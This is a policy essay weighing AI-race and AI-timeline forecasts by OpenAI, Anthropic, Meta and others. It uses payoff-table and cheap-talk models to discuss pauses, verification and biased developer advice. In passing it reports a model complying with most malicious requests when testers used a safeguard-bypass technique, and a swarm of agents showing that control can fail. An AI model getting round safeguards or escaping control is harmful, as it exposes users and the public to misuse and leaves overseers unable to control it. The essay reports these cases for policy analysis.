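OpenAI (2025) made the argument in its March submission for the White House's AI Action Plan. It wrote that America was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". The 2030 date describes the Party's ambition, not how likely China is to succeed.

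OpenAI argued that China stood to gain from each of the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. It proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and get relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. It did not propose a compulsory federal rule to replace them, or estimate how much the state laws would slow companies down. A legislator would need that estimate before concluding that the laws put the American lead at risk.

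Its boldest forecast was that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies lost the protection of fair use, the copyright doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, says Chinese companies have plenty of data and excellent researchers, but argues that neither matters without enough computing power. If so, losing fair use would hurt American companies but would be unlikely to decide the race on its own.

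Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects "transformative" AI. In the first, Washington has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second, Washington has not tightened them and Chinese models are only a few months behind. In this account, Chinese companies stay close by smuggling chips, renting chips in foreign data centres, and using distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

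| Subject | OpenAI, March 2025 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | China "should continue to be subject to strict export controls" | "Close the loopholes: Smuggled chips, foreign data center access, and SME" (chipmaking equipment) |
| Energy and permitting | "A National Transmission Highway Act"; "categorical exclusions to the National Environmental Policy Act" | No request |
| State laws | "preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security" | No request |
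| Copyright | "ensure that our copyright system continues to support American AI leadership" | No request |
| Copying of American models | No specific request | "Restrict model access and deter distillation attacks" |
| Sales abroad | "Coordinate global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips" | "Champion the export of American AI" |

Anthropic had asked for electricity in its March 2025 letter, so a blank cell in its column means only that this paper left out the request, and the company may still want it. Both companies want the government to promote American AI abroad, which would help their sales whether or not the forecast is right.

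The two companies also disagree about how a race affects safety rules. OpenAI treated state safety rules as a handicap in the race. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate, so a long lead would give democracies time to write rules. A lawmaker who accepts everything both companies say about China could therefore support or oppose a safety bill.

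Anthropic offers some evidence that a Chinese lead would be worse for safety. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse by ordinary users. Anthropic's larger claim is that the Chinese state would use powerful AI for repression and military advantage. That claim depends on a judgement about the Party, and Anthropic supports it by citing the surveillance system in Xinjiang. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* questions the idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins. Anthropic also rejects this idea and expects the contest to continue.

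### Whatever anyone does, or unless governments coordinate

"AI cannot be stopped" can mean that powerful AI will arrive whatever anyone does, or that it will arrive unless governments coordinate. If the first forecast is true, a treaty is pointless, but if only the second is true, it is a reason to seek one.

Developers move between the unconditional and conditional views. In a company statement that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic justifies its existence with the unconditional forecast as a premise: "if powerful AI is coming regardless". In June 2026 the company took the conditional view. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports the company as saying that a real pause would need major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

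Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He reasoned that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. In the next sentence he called for the industry to slow down. On December 6 he wrote on X that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause" that included China, "then yes, we should do it". The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes him as adding that the chances were very low, particularly of keeping a pause in place for long, "but we should try".

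The two statements roughly agree on feasibility, since "very low" is close to what people mean by infeasible. They are harder to reconcile on desirability, because he called a pause undesirable in November and six days later said it was one that "we should do". The most likely explanation is that in November he meant a pause that China would not join, since his first reason applies only to that kind. But he did not say so, and an official who read only the essay would have concluded that Anthropic opposed a treaty on principle.

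### How a belief can produce the race

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to hold back or race, and each values the outcomes as in the table below. The first number in each cell is the value to the United States, and the second is the value to China. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
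| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, and each does worst if it holds back alone. Let q be the probability that the United States assigns to China holding back. Holding back is then worth 4q to the United States, and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1, so holding back is better if q is above one half.

A government that believes nobody can stop AI puts q, the chance that the other government will hold back, near zero, so it races. The other government sees this, lowers its own estimate, and races too. Each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 4 they could have had, and the forecast comes true because both believed it. If each had put q at 60%, both would have held back. The pressure to move first that Fisher and Severini describe works through these estimates.

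Domestic advocacy can have a similar effect. Leahy and Gabe, who campaign on AI risk, describe talking to safety researchers, investors and politicians who would like AGI progress to stop but think a halt is infeasible, and so publicly argue only for milder measures. Each person who does this makes a halt look slightly less popular than it is.

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 3 that a country gets for racing while the other holds back. If that payoff were 5, racing would be worth 4q + 1, which is more than the 4q from holding back for any q. The race would then be inevitable whatever the countries believed, at least if no one could enforce an agreement. Anthropic was in effect arguing for a high payoff when it told the government, in a comment on chip export rules, that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". People who think the winner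 of a race would probably lose control of its own AI put the payoff much lower.

Verification can make an agreement hold even when winning alone is worth 5. Suppose that inspectors catch cheating with probability d, early enough for the other side to start racing as well. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − d) + d, which is less than the 4 from honest restraint once d exceeds 25%. But if winning alone is worth 100, inspectors must catch cheating 97% of the time. So the forecast that the winner takes everything makes the race look most urgent and also makes a treaty hardest to police. Anyone who doubts that forecast can accept much weaker inspection.

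Export controls could make China either more or less willing to hold back. If they cut what China can gain by racing alone from 3 to 2, China should hold back whenever it thinks the chance of American restraint is above a third, rather than above a half. This is close to Anthropic's view that a large lead improves the prospects for safety talks. But Beijing may also read the controls as a sign that America is racing. In his September essay, Amodei proposed global coordination and also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to ..." (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). That reply does not show that Beijing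 would have agreed to more without the chip request.

### Evidence that the pace depends on policy

On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licences for foreign data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI missed a November date for its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation.

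These expectations come from anonymous sources, and a company that is running late has a reason to blame Washington. But Chinese executives have said similar things on the record, contradicting their own state media. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes the head of DeepSeek as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

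The best evidence on the other side is Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, which approached the performance of the leading American systems in July 2026 although the company had much less computing power. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, also reports allegations that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia hardware and improperly extracted capabilities from American models. K3's performance means that chips matter less than Anthropic thinks, unless the allegations are true, in which case the controls leaked. Moonshot did run short of chips soon after the release, and Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reported that it had stopped taking new subscribers.

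Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter chip controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. How long that lead would last depends partly on how fast better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If Chinese developers get the same algorithms, they would close an 11-fold gap in about 26 months at the slow rate and 7 months at the fast one. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months falls within that range. The company would say that this calculation underestimates how long China would take, because more computing power also allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms.

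This evidence counts against the unconditional forecast. A developer that asks for chip controls believes that governments can change how fast AI advances, at least in China, and OpenAI, in complaining about state laws, assumes that governments can slow it in America too. It does not follow that anyone can stop AI, since doubling Moonshot's release interval only delays its models.

### Whether a halt could be verified

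Barnett writes that a halt would require governments to prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training cheaper. Each country would also have to let others check its compliance. The plan relies on the concentration that makes export controls possible. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and American companies depend on the same factories.

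The usual reply is that nobody could verify compliance, and Barnett concedes much of this. Smuggled chips leave no records. Countries may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes. If the parties stop trusting the monitoring devices on chips, they might have to switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it, which would also mean losing the economic benefit of existing AI. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* cites nuclear agreements, in which verification technology let rivals cooperate without much trust. The analogy is weakest once a dangerous model exists. Training one may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few can run it, and no country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

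Whether a halt is feasible depends on when governments attempt it. Barnett argues that cheaper training, more widely distributed chips and the release of dangerous models could each make a halt infeasible, in some cases almost irreversibly. A forecast that AI cannot be stopped could be wrong in 2026 but right a few years later because governments acted on it and built no means of stopping AI.

The objection also applies to slowing or steering AI, which Barnett notes needs largely the same machinery as stopping it if countries want high assurance. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the most realistic route to a worldwide slowdown is for democracies to constrain China through security and export measures while the Communist Party limits AI out of fear for its own power. This route would need less machinery because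 neither part requires China to let anyone inspect its data centres. But it does require the Party to restrain itself while it is behind, and Amodei's own argument for staying ahead assumes that the Party is trying to catch up.

### How long a pause would need to last

If America led China in AI by the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, American companies could in principle spend an extra year or two on safety research, as Amodei wants, without China's agreement. However, Anthropic currently puts the lead at "at least several months".

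Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that AI development must slow for many years, far longer than any American lead would last, so a deal with China is probably unavoidable. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing. The proposal is a bet that pausing first would lead China to expect more American restraint, and the option to resume limits what the United States could lose.

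Lifland also used a model to estimate how much Amodei's own measures would delay the full automation of AI research. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. The estimated delay from this law is about two months, even on generous assumptions. For Anthropic's voluntary version, a 14-day wait, it is about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

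Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, goes further and wants the companies to stop unilaterally. He calculates that even if six more generations of Claude came between the start of runaway self-improvement and the loss of control, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He would dispute the payoff table's ranking of holding back alone as the worst outcome. If the race ends in catastrophe for everyone, a company that drops out loses nothing it would have kept, and its exit may delay the catastrophe.

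Someone who expects a treaty to fail can still support preparing for one. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It proposed this after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Preparation is far less burdensome than a pause, so a much smaller chance of success would justify it, by the arithmetic used earlier for disclosure laws.

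## Forecasts that powerful AI is far off or that progress will level off

An official who expects powerful AI in the 2040s has little reason to prepare a treaty or pass an expensive law for it now. People who cite distant forecasts against regulation usually say that the harm is speculative, so a rule written today would be premature. They add that such a rule would most burden small companies and open developers, who publish their models for anyone to run and modify, and would draw attention away from harms AI already causes.

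A distant forecast supports waiting less than it appears to. Suppose a legislator thinks powerful AI is as likely as not within 15 years, with the same chance each year. As in the earlier example, a law takes two years to come into force, and the legislator can start now or two years later. The chance that the capability arrives in the two years when only the earlier law would be in force is about 8%, compared with 25% on Kokotajlo's forecast. With the earlier harm of 100, the rule saves 4 and costs 10, so the legislator should wait. But if the harm is 10,000, the same rule saves about 400. A distant date is therefore not enough by itself to justify delaying a rule against a catastrophe, and people who argue for waiting usually also have to argue that the catastrophe is unproven or that the rule would not prevent it.

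### "Much too early"

In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) quoted Demis Hassabis, an AI developer whose company Google already owned, as an example of the view that AI policy was premature. Hassabis had said, "I think it's much too early to think about regulation."

Hassabis takes a more careful position in the full interview, BBC's *Google’s Demis Hassabis*, from about 2015. He said nobody yet knew what should be regulated. He expected research over the next decade to show how to build machines' goals and which values to give them, which he thought would suggest what a regulatory framework should contain. He also wanted people to debate the concerns immediately, "decades before" AI had any power worth worrying about. The Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?* reports that in a lecture from around the same time, he put human-level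 AI "many decades away" and again wanted the debate to start at once.

Anyone who says it is too early to regulate implies that it won't always be, and a legislator can ask when that will change. Hassabis expected the necessary knowledge in about ten years, which more or less answers the question.

The academics Brundage and Bryson argued in 2016 that the case for waiting was already wrong. AI was affecting billions of people through search engines and navigation, they said, so it was hardly in its infancy. They also objected to equating policy with restriction, because governments also fund research and set standards, and such choices can matter most while a technology is young. Their argument works well against someone who wants no AI policy at all, but less well against Hassabis, who was talking about regulation and had a specific reason for delay.

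### LeCun in the Senate and in the newspapers

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023 that human-level intelligence was "still out of reach" (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He said researchers had repeatedly and wrongly expected a new idea to lead to machines as intelligent as people. He thought large language models could neither plan nor reason, and expected systems able to plan in the real world "over the next decade, probably". He imagined human-level assistants "a decade or two from now", and added that the number might be wrong.

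LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, wrote of an "urgent need" for governments to set common AI standards, and did not tell the senators that it was too early to regulate. He welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But he asked that open-source AI "not be regulated out of existence", which was also Meta's commercial concern.

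In the Senate he had not used his forecast to argue against rules, but he did so the next month in an interview with the *Financial Times*. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*, he called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He compared regulating AI to regulating aviation before modern aeroplanes existed. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he also warned that premature rules could strengthen the largest companies, and said that calls for regulation amounted to regulatory capture.

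LeCun's forecast of a "decade or two" was not far from the forecasts of people who wanted strict rules, and it falls within Bengio's range of a few years to decades. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, had told senators in July 2023 that he, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, had all revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. Bengio and LeCun disagreed about the law because Bengio gave more weight to the early end of his range and LeCun thought that publishing models made AI safer.

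Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, said that social media companies had also warned about killing innovation in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and that Congress had still done nothing about them. The comparison shows that lawmakers can postpone regulation as "too early" indefinitely if nobody specifies what would justify acting.

### California's SB 1047

The 2024 campaign against SB 1047 combined most elements of the argument. According to VentureBeat, the bill would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take appropriate safety measures. It covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train.

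In a letter from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat and a representative from Silicon Valley, called the bill's requirements premature because the science of testing models was in its infancy and the government guidance the bill relied on did not yet exist. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill largely ignored. She also predicted that developers would stop publishing models if they were liable for what others did with them.

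Business groups made similar arguments and cited officials in support. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, called the harms "entirely theoretical" in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) and referred to a letter from House Democrats. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter. The investor Andrew Ng had already told a Senate forum that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped" (*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, 2023).

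In the passages of its letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta objected that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required and that its obligations on open-source providers were "unrealistic", but made no forecast. LeCun made the forecast separately. After more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, he wrote that many of its supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed their inexperience and "wild overestimates" of their employers' lead. If the employees did exaggerate, commercial interest is an unlikely explanation, because their claims supported a law that most of their employers opposed.

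The objection about small companies is only partly right. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that it did not cover startups or ban open models, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had misrepresented which developers it covered. But Lofgren's concern was that small companies build on models that large ones give away, and would suffer if the large ones stopped. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which work on open-source software and models, also warned on their own behalf of the danger to open developers. This objection would be just as true if powerful AI were two years off, although publishing a model would then be more dangerous.

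The claim that the bill would draw attention away from present problems is weaker, since about 30 other AI bills were still moving through the California legislature that August. The argument that the bill was premature also doesn't explain why Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about its whistleblower protections in their lengthy letters, as The Markup (2024) found. Lofgren asked the legislature to put the bill aside but supported those protections. They impose little burden and bring out information, so they make sense even if powerful AI is decades away. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

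### GPT-5 and the talk of a plateau

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to widespread disappointment, much of which had little to do with the limits of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, wrote that users disliked the model's colder personality so much that OpenAI brought back the previous model, GPT-4o. Altman was predicting that the company would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, so OpenAI itself was not forecasting a plateau.

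*GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, blamed the headlines about GPT-5 on its name. It argued that they might have been different if OpenAI had given that name to o3, a strong model it had released earlier in the year. The article predicted that policymakers would accept the story of a slowdown and see preparing for powerful AI as less urgent. It cited a post by David Sacks, a technology investor and President Trump's adviser on AI.

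In a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because they had assumed a "rapid take-off", in which one model improves itself and leaves the others behind. He said that the leading models instead had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were specialising. He did not claim that progress had stopped, and acknowledged "strong improvement". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quotes his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

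Sacks's evidence shows that no company had pulled far ahead by August 2025. It is weak evidence about how fast AI is improving, because two companies whose models both improve tenfold a year would also keep overtaking each other if they released them at different times. An official who read the post as a reason to expect slow progress would be inferring something Sacks did not write.

Fortune (2025) discussed the post alongside a public quarrel between Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which supplies chips to most AI developers. A chip supplier would lose from a forecast that progress will soon level off, because customers would order fewer chips, and from a forecast of danger, which encourages export controls. It gains most from a forecast of steady progress without catastrophe. Sacks made that kind of forecast, but as an official he had a different reason, since the administration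 already favoured light regulation. By January 2026, he was warning that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race (Fortune, 2026). He had earlier argued that the danger was overstated and now argued that rivals would not wait, but both arguments supported the same policy.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best case for expecting slow change. Both are Princeton computer scientists who do not work for a developer. Both sides of the earlier debates had reason to know their work, since LeCun cited Narayanan on misinformation in his Senate testimony and Lofgren's letter cited a paper led by Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, so they have some stake in scepticism, though a much smaller one than Meta's.

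Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have large effects, but over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They don't predict that models will stop improving. They separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from adoption, the slow process in which people and organisations change how they work. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous have good reasons to adopt new tools slowly. Some skills can only be learned by acting in the real world, where every trial takes time and can do damage.

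They also argue that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at tasks such as predicting political events, which are inherently uncertain. They think people can keep control of AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They therefore recommend resilience, meaning defences that work no matter who has the technology, and oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies. They want governments to fund research on risks and to monitor how people use AI and how it fails.

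Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside LeCun, made a similar argument in 2023. He said that new general-purpose technologies take decades to raise productivity and that armed forces adopt them slowly, so "we do have time". But he thought sensible rules would help adoption in the long run, because an unsafe technology can provoke a backlash. Slow adoption therefore supports having rules that people can revise as they learn, rather than no rules.

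Progress in 2026 has its most direct effect where adoption is fast. The companies that build AI can use it as soon as it works, without a regulator's permission or a redesigned factory. Kokotajlo told the Senate that AI already wrote almost all the code at the leading companies, and Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for a doubled pace of progress. Slow adoption elsewhere does little to slow this use of AI to build better AI. Criminals can also adopt AI quickly, so the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview became a risk without any change in how ordinary organisations work. Narayanan and Kapoor can correctly reply that defenders get the same tools, but defenders work in organisations that are slower to adopt them.

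The evidence on control is mixed. The swarm of agents that alarmed Amodei shows that control can fail in practice, but it did little damage, as someone who trusts ordinary security measures would have predicted.

Better models do not refute the sceptics' central economic claim, that AI will change the economy slowly. Even if a model does a lawyer's work perfectly in a test, the result does not show how soon courts, clients and insurers will accept it. Only years of data on jobs and productivity can settle that. A sceptic can therefore accept that powerful AI may exist by 2028 and still expect ordinary life to change slowly. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between a capability existing and being widely used. Slow adoption is a reason to delay only rules about uses, such as employment or medicine. It is a weak argument against rules on dangerous models, which can cause harm before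 most people adopt them.

### Who changed position

Hassabis's forecasts and advice both changed over about a decade.

| Date | Forecast | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| About 2015 | Human-level AI "many decades away" | Debate now, regulate later |
| May 2023 | AGI "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | Develop it cautiously, with controlled experiments |
| February 2025 | "relatively short timelines" | More work by economists and philosophers on life after AGI |
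| May 2026 | Around 2030, perhaps 2029 | Governments should prepare with more urgency |
| July 2026 | Today's cyber risks are "warning shots" | A US watchdog that screens frontier models and can coordinate a slowdown |

Bove (2023) reported the 2023 forecast in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*. Axios reported the February 2025 forecast in *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) and the July 2026 proposal in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

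Evidence explains his change of position better than commercial interest does. In 2015 he expected to know what to regulate in about ten years, and in 2026, when he could point to cyber risks, he proposed a regulator. His forecast dates moved as AI improved. Commercial interest may have shaped the details of the proposal, since the AI industry would fund the regulator and a company of Google's size could bear the cost of screening more easily than a small rival. But Google could have avoided that cost by continuing to say that it was too early to regulate.

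In mid-2025 Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, and in July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, which said that superintelligence was "now in sight". Less than two years earlier, Meta's chief scientist had told senators that human-level AI was out of reach. Zuckerberg said the company had seen glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, but gave no measurements. Meta was also recovering from the poor reception of its Llama 4 models and offering very large sums to hire its rivals' researchers, who were unlikely to join a laboratory that thought the goal was decades away.

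Meta kept opposing strict rules after its forecast reversed. That same July it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and in August it began funding a political committee to support California candidates who favoured light regulation. If Meta had opposed strict rules because it thought powerful AI was far off, the new forecast should have softened its opposition. Its letter on SB 1047, however, had based its objections on missing benchmarks and the burden on open models. Zuckerberg's letter weakened the argument about open models too, because it said Meta would have to be careful about which models it published.

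LeCun kept his forecast and left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds a different kind of AI from large language models, an approach he had already described to the senators as his own research. He had continued to doubt language models after Meta staked its future on reaching superintelligence, which is good evidence that he was not doing so to help Meta. However, his new company depends on his being right.

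## Why a developer may overstate or understate

Meta had reason to describe superintelligence as distant while it was giving its models away and opposing SB 1047, and reason to describe it as close once it was hiring researchers. Most developers have reasons to do both at the same time. A public forecast reaches investors, job candidates, customers, officials and competitors, and the company would like each group to believe something slightly different.

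A developer can overstate or understate how soon AI will be powerful and how dangerous it will be. Investors mostly reward exaggeration about speed. Overstating the danger helps mainly with governments, and only if the developer wants the rules an alarmed government would write.

| Audience | What a company can gain by overstating | What it can gain by understating |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | A higher valuation, money for data centres | Less worry about lawsuits, bans or missed dates |
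| Recruits | Researchers who want to be where the breakthrough happens, or to make it safe | Staff who would refuse to build something they thought dangerous |
| Customers | Interest in a product that sounds powerful | Confidence that the product is safe to rely on |
| Regulators | Subsidies, electricity, controls on foreign rivals, rules that only large firms can afford | No approval regime, less liability, a calmer public |
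| Rivals | Discouraged entrants, support for a joint slowdown | Competitors who see no need to speed up |

Rent-seeking is the pursuit of profit through lobbying and regulation at the public's expense. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that governments encourage it when they favour certain companies with subsidies and national security contracts. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both asked the US government for help with electricity, and one reason they gave was that very capable AI was approaching.

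The incentive to understate is strongest in formal paperwork. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) explains that if a law's obligations rise with a system's assessed risk, a company gains by reducing its formal exposure, whether or not the harm also falls. A company may therefore sound alarmed in public but calm in its own risk assessments, since a general warning about AI triggers no obligations, while a finding that next month's model is dangerous may delay a product. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that an Anthropic risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

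### What a biased adviser can still convey

A listener can learn something from a biased adviser without believing everything it says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much an informed speaker can convey by cheap talk to a listener with different interests. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course on game theory (2024) gives the simplest case, which fits a developer and a regulator well.

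Let t be the true closeness of danger, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (remote) to 1 (imminent). Only the developer knows t. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to equal t, while the developer wants it to equal t + b, where b is the developer's bias, which the regulator knows. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants.

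Suppose b is 0.1 and the regulator believes any number the developer reports. A developer that knows t is 0.5 will report 0.6 and get exactly what it wants. A regulator that expects this will subtract 0.1, so the developer will report 0.7. Because each side can keep adjusting to the other in this way, exact numbers cannot be credible.

Vaguer messages can be. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", and switches from one to the other at a cut c. A regulator that hears "low" knows that t lies between 0 and c, and sets strictness in the middle, at c/2. If it hears "high", it chooses (1 + c)/2. For the developer to use the words this way, it must be indifferent between them when t is exactly at the cut. Its preferred strictness there, c + b, must then lie halfway between the two responses:

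c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], so c = ½ − 2b

| Bias b | Cut | Response to "low" | Response to "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (wants stricter rules) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| −0.1 (wants looser rules) | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 or more | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, a developer with t = 0.2 wants strictness of 0.3, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "low". A developer with t = 0.4 wants 0.5 and says "high". Neither gains by switching messages. A third credible message would require a bias below one-twelfth (about 0.083). When the bias reaches 0.25, the cut falls to 0, the developer says "high" whatever it knows, and the regulator learns nothing.

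Even so, hearing only "low" or "high" helps the regulator considerably. Its average squared error is 0.083 with no message and 0.031 with a message from a developer whose bias is 0.1, a reduction of 63%. The developer also benefits when the regulator is better informed. Its average loss is 0.041 when it can only say "low" or "high", and would be 0.010 if the regulator could see t directly. So even a company that wants stricter rules than the public does has a selfish reason to let inspectors in, and self-interest is enough to explain Anthropic's offer to admit embedded evaluators.

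In the bottom row, a regulator that decides a developer is hopelessly biased goes back to 0.5, the strictness it would have chosen if the developer had kept quiet, rather than to 0. Proof that a company exaggerates is a reason to ignore its forecast and look for other evidence, but not a reason to think the danger is remote.

The model assumes that developers know t, which is too generous, since nobody knows how close the dangers of the 2030s are. But it also understates how much developers can credibly say, because it has only one scale, from remote to imminent. Wolitzky shows that a speaker with more than one thing to talk about can often say something credible. In his example, a seller with two goods wants the customer to buy one and doesn't care which. The seller can't credibly call both goods excellent, but can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one-half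 to two-thirds. Similarly, a developer that wants strict rules on everything may be unable to say credibly how dangerous AI is overall, but it can still be believed about whether cyberattacks are a more pressing danger than biological weapons. That comparison stops being credible if the developer would profit more from rules on one danger than on the other.

### Statements against interest

The regulator responds more strongly to a message that goes against the developer's preference. Before hearing anything, the regulator would choose 0.5. When a developer that wants strict rules says "high", the regulator raises its choice by only 0.15, because this developer says "high" 70% of the time. When the developer says "low", the regulator lowers its choice by 0.35. With a developer that wants loose rules, the numbers are reversed, so "high" raises the choice by 0.35 and "low" lowers it by 0.15.

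Political scientists have made the same point about governments. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) builds on a 1985 model by Randall Calvert to argue that a biased adviser can tell leaders things that a neutral one cannot. When an adviser who usually favors a policy recommends against it, leaders learn that something is wrong with the policy. By this reasoning, Zuckerberg's remark that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published is stronger evidence of danger than a similar remark from Anthropic would be, because Meta had spent years defending open models. Likewise, Amodei's complaint about rigid safety requirements deserves attention because he was asking for rules at the time.

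A listener must know which way a speaker is biased, and people disagree about which way AI developers are biased on policy. A developer's warning about its own product seems to go against its interest, but it also advertises how powerful the product is. A listener who thinks a developer wants loose rules when it wants strict ones will respond to "high" with 0.85 when the right response is 0.65.

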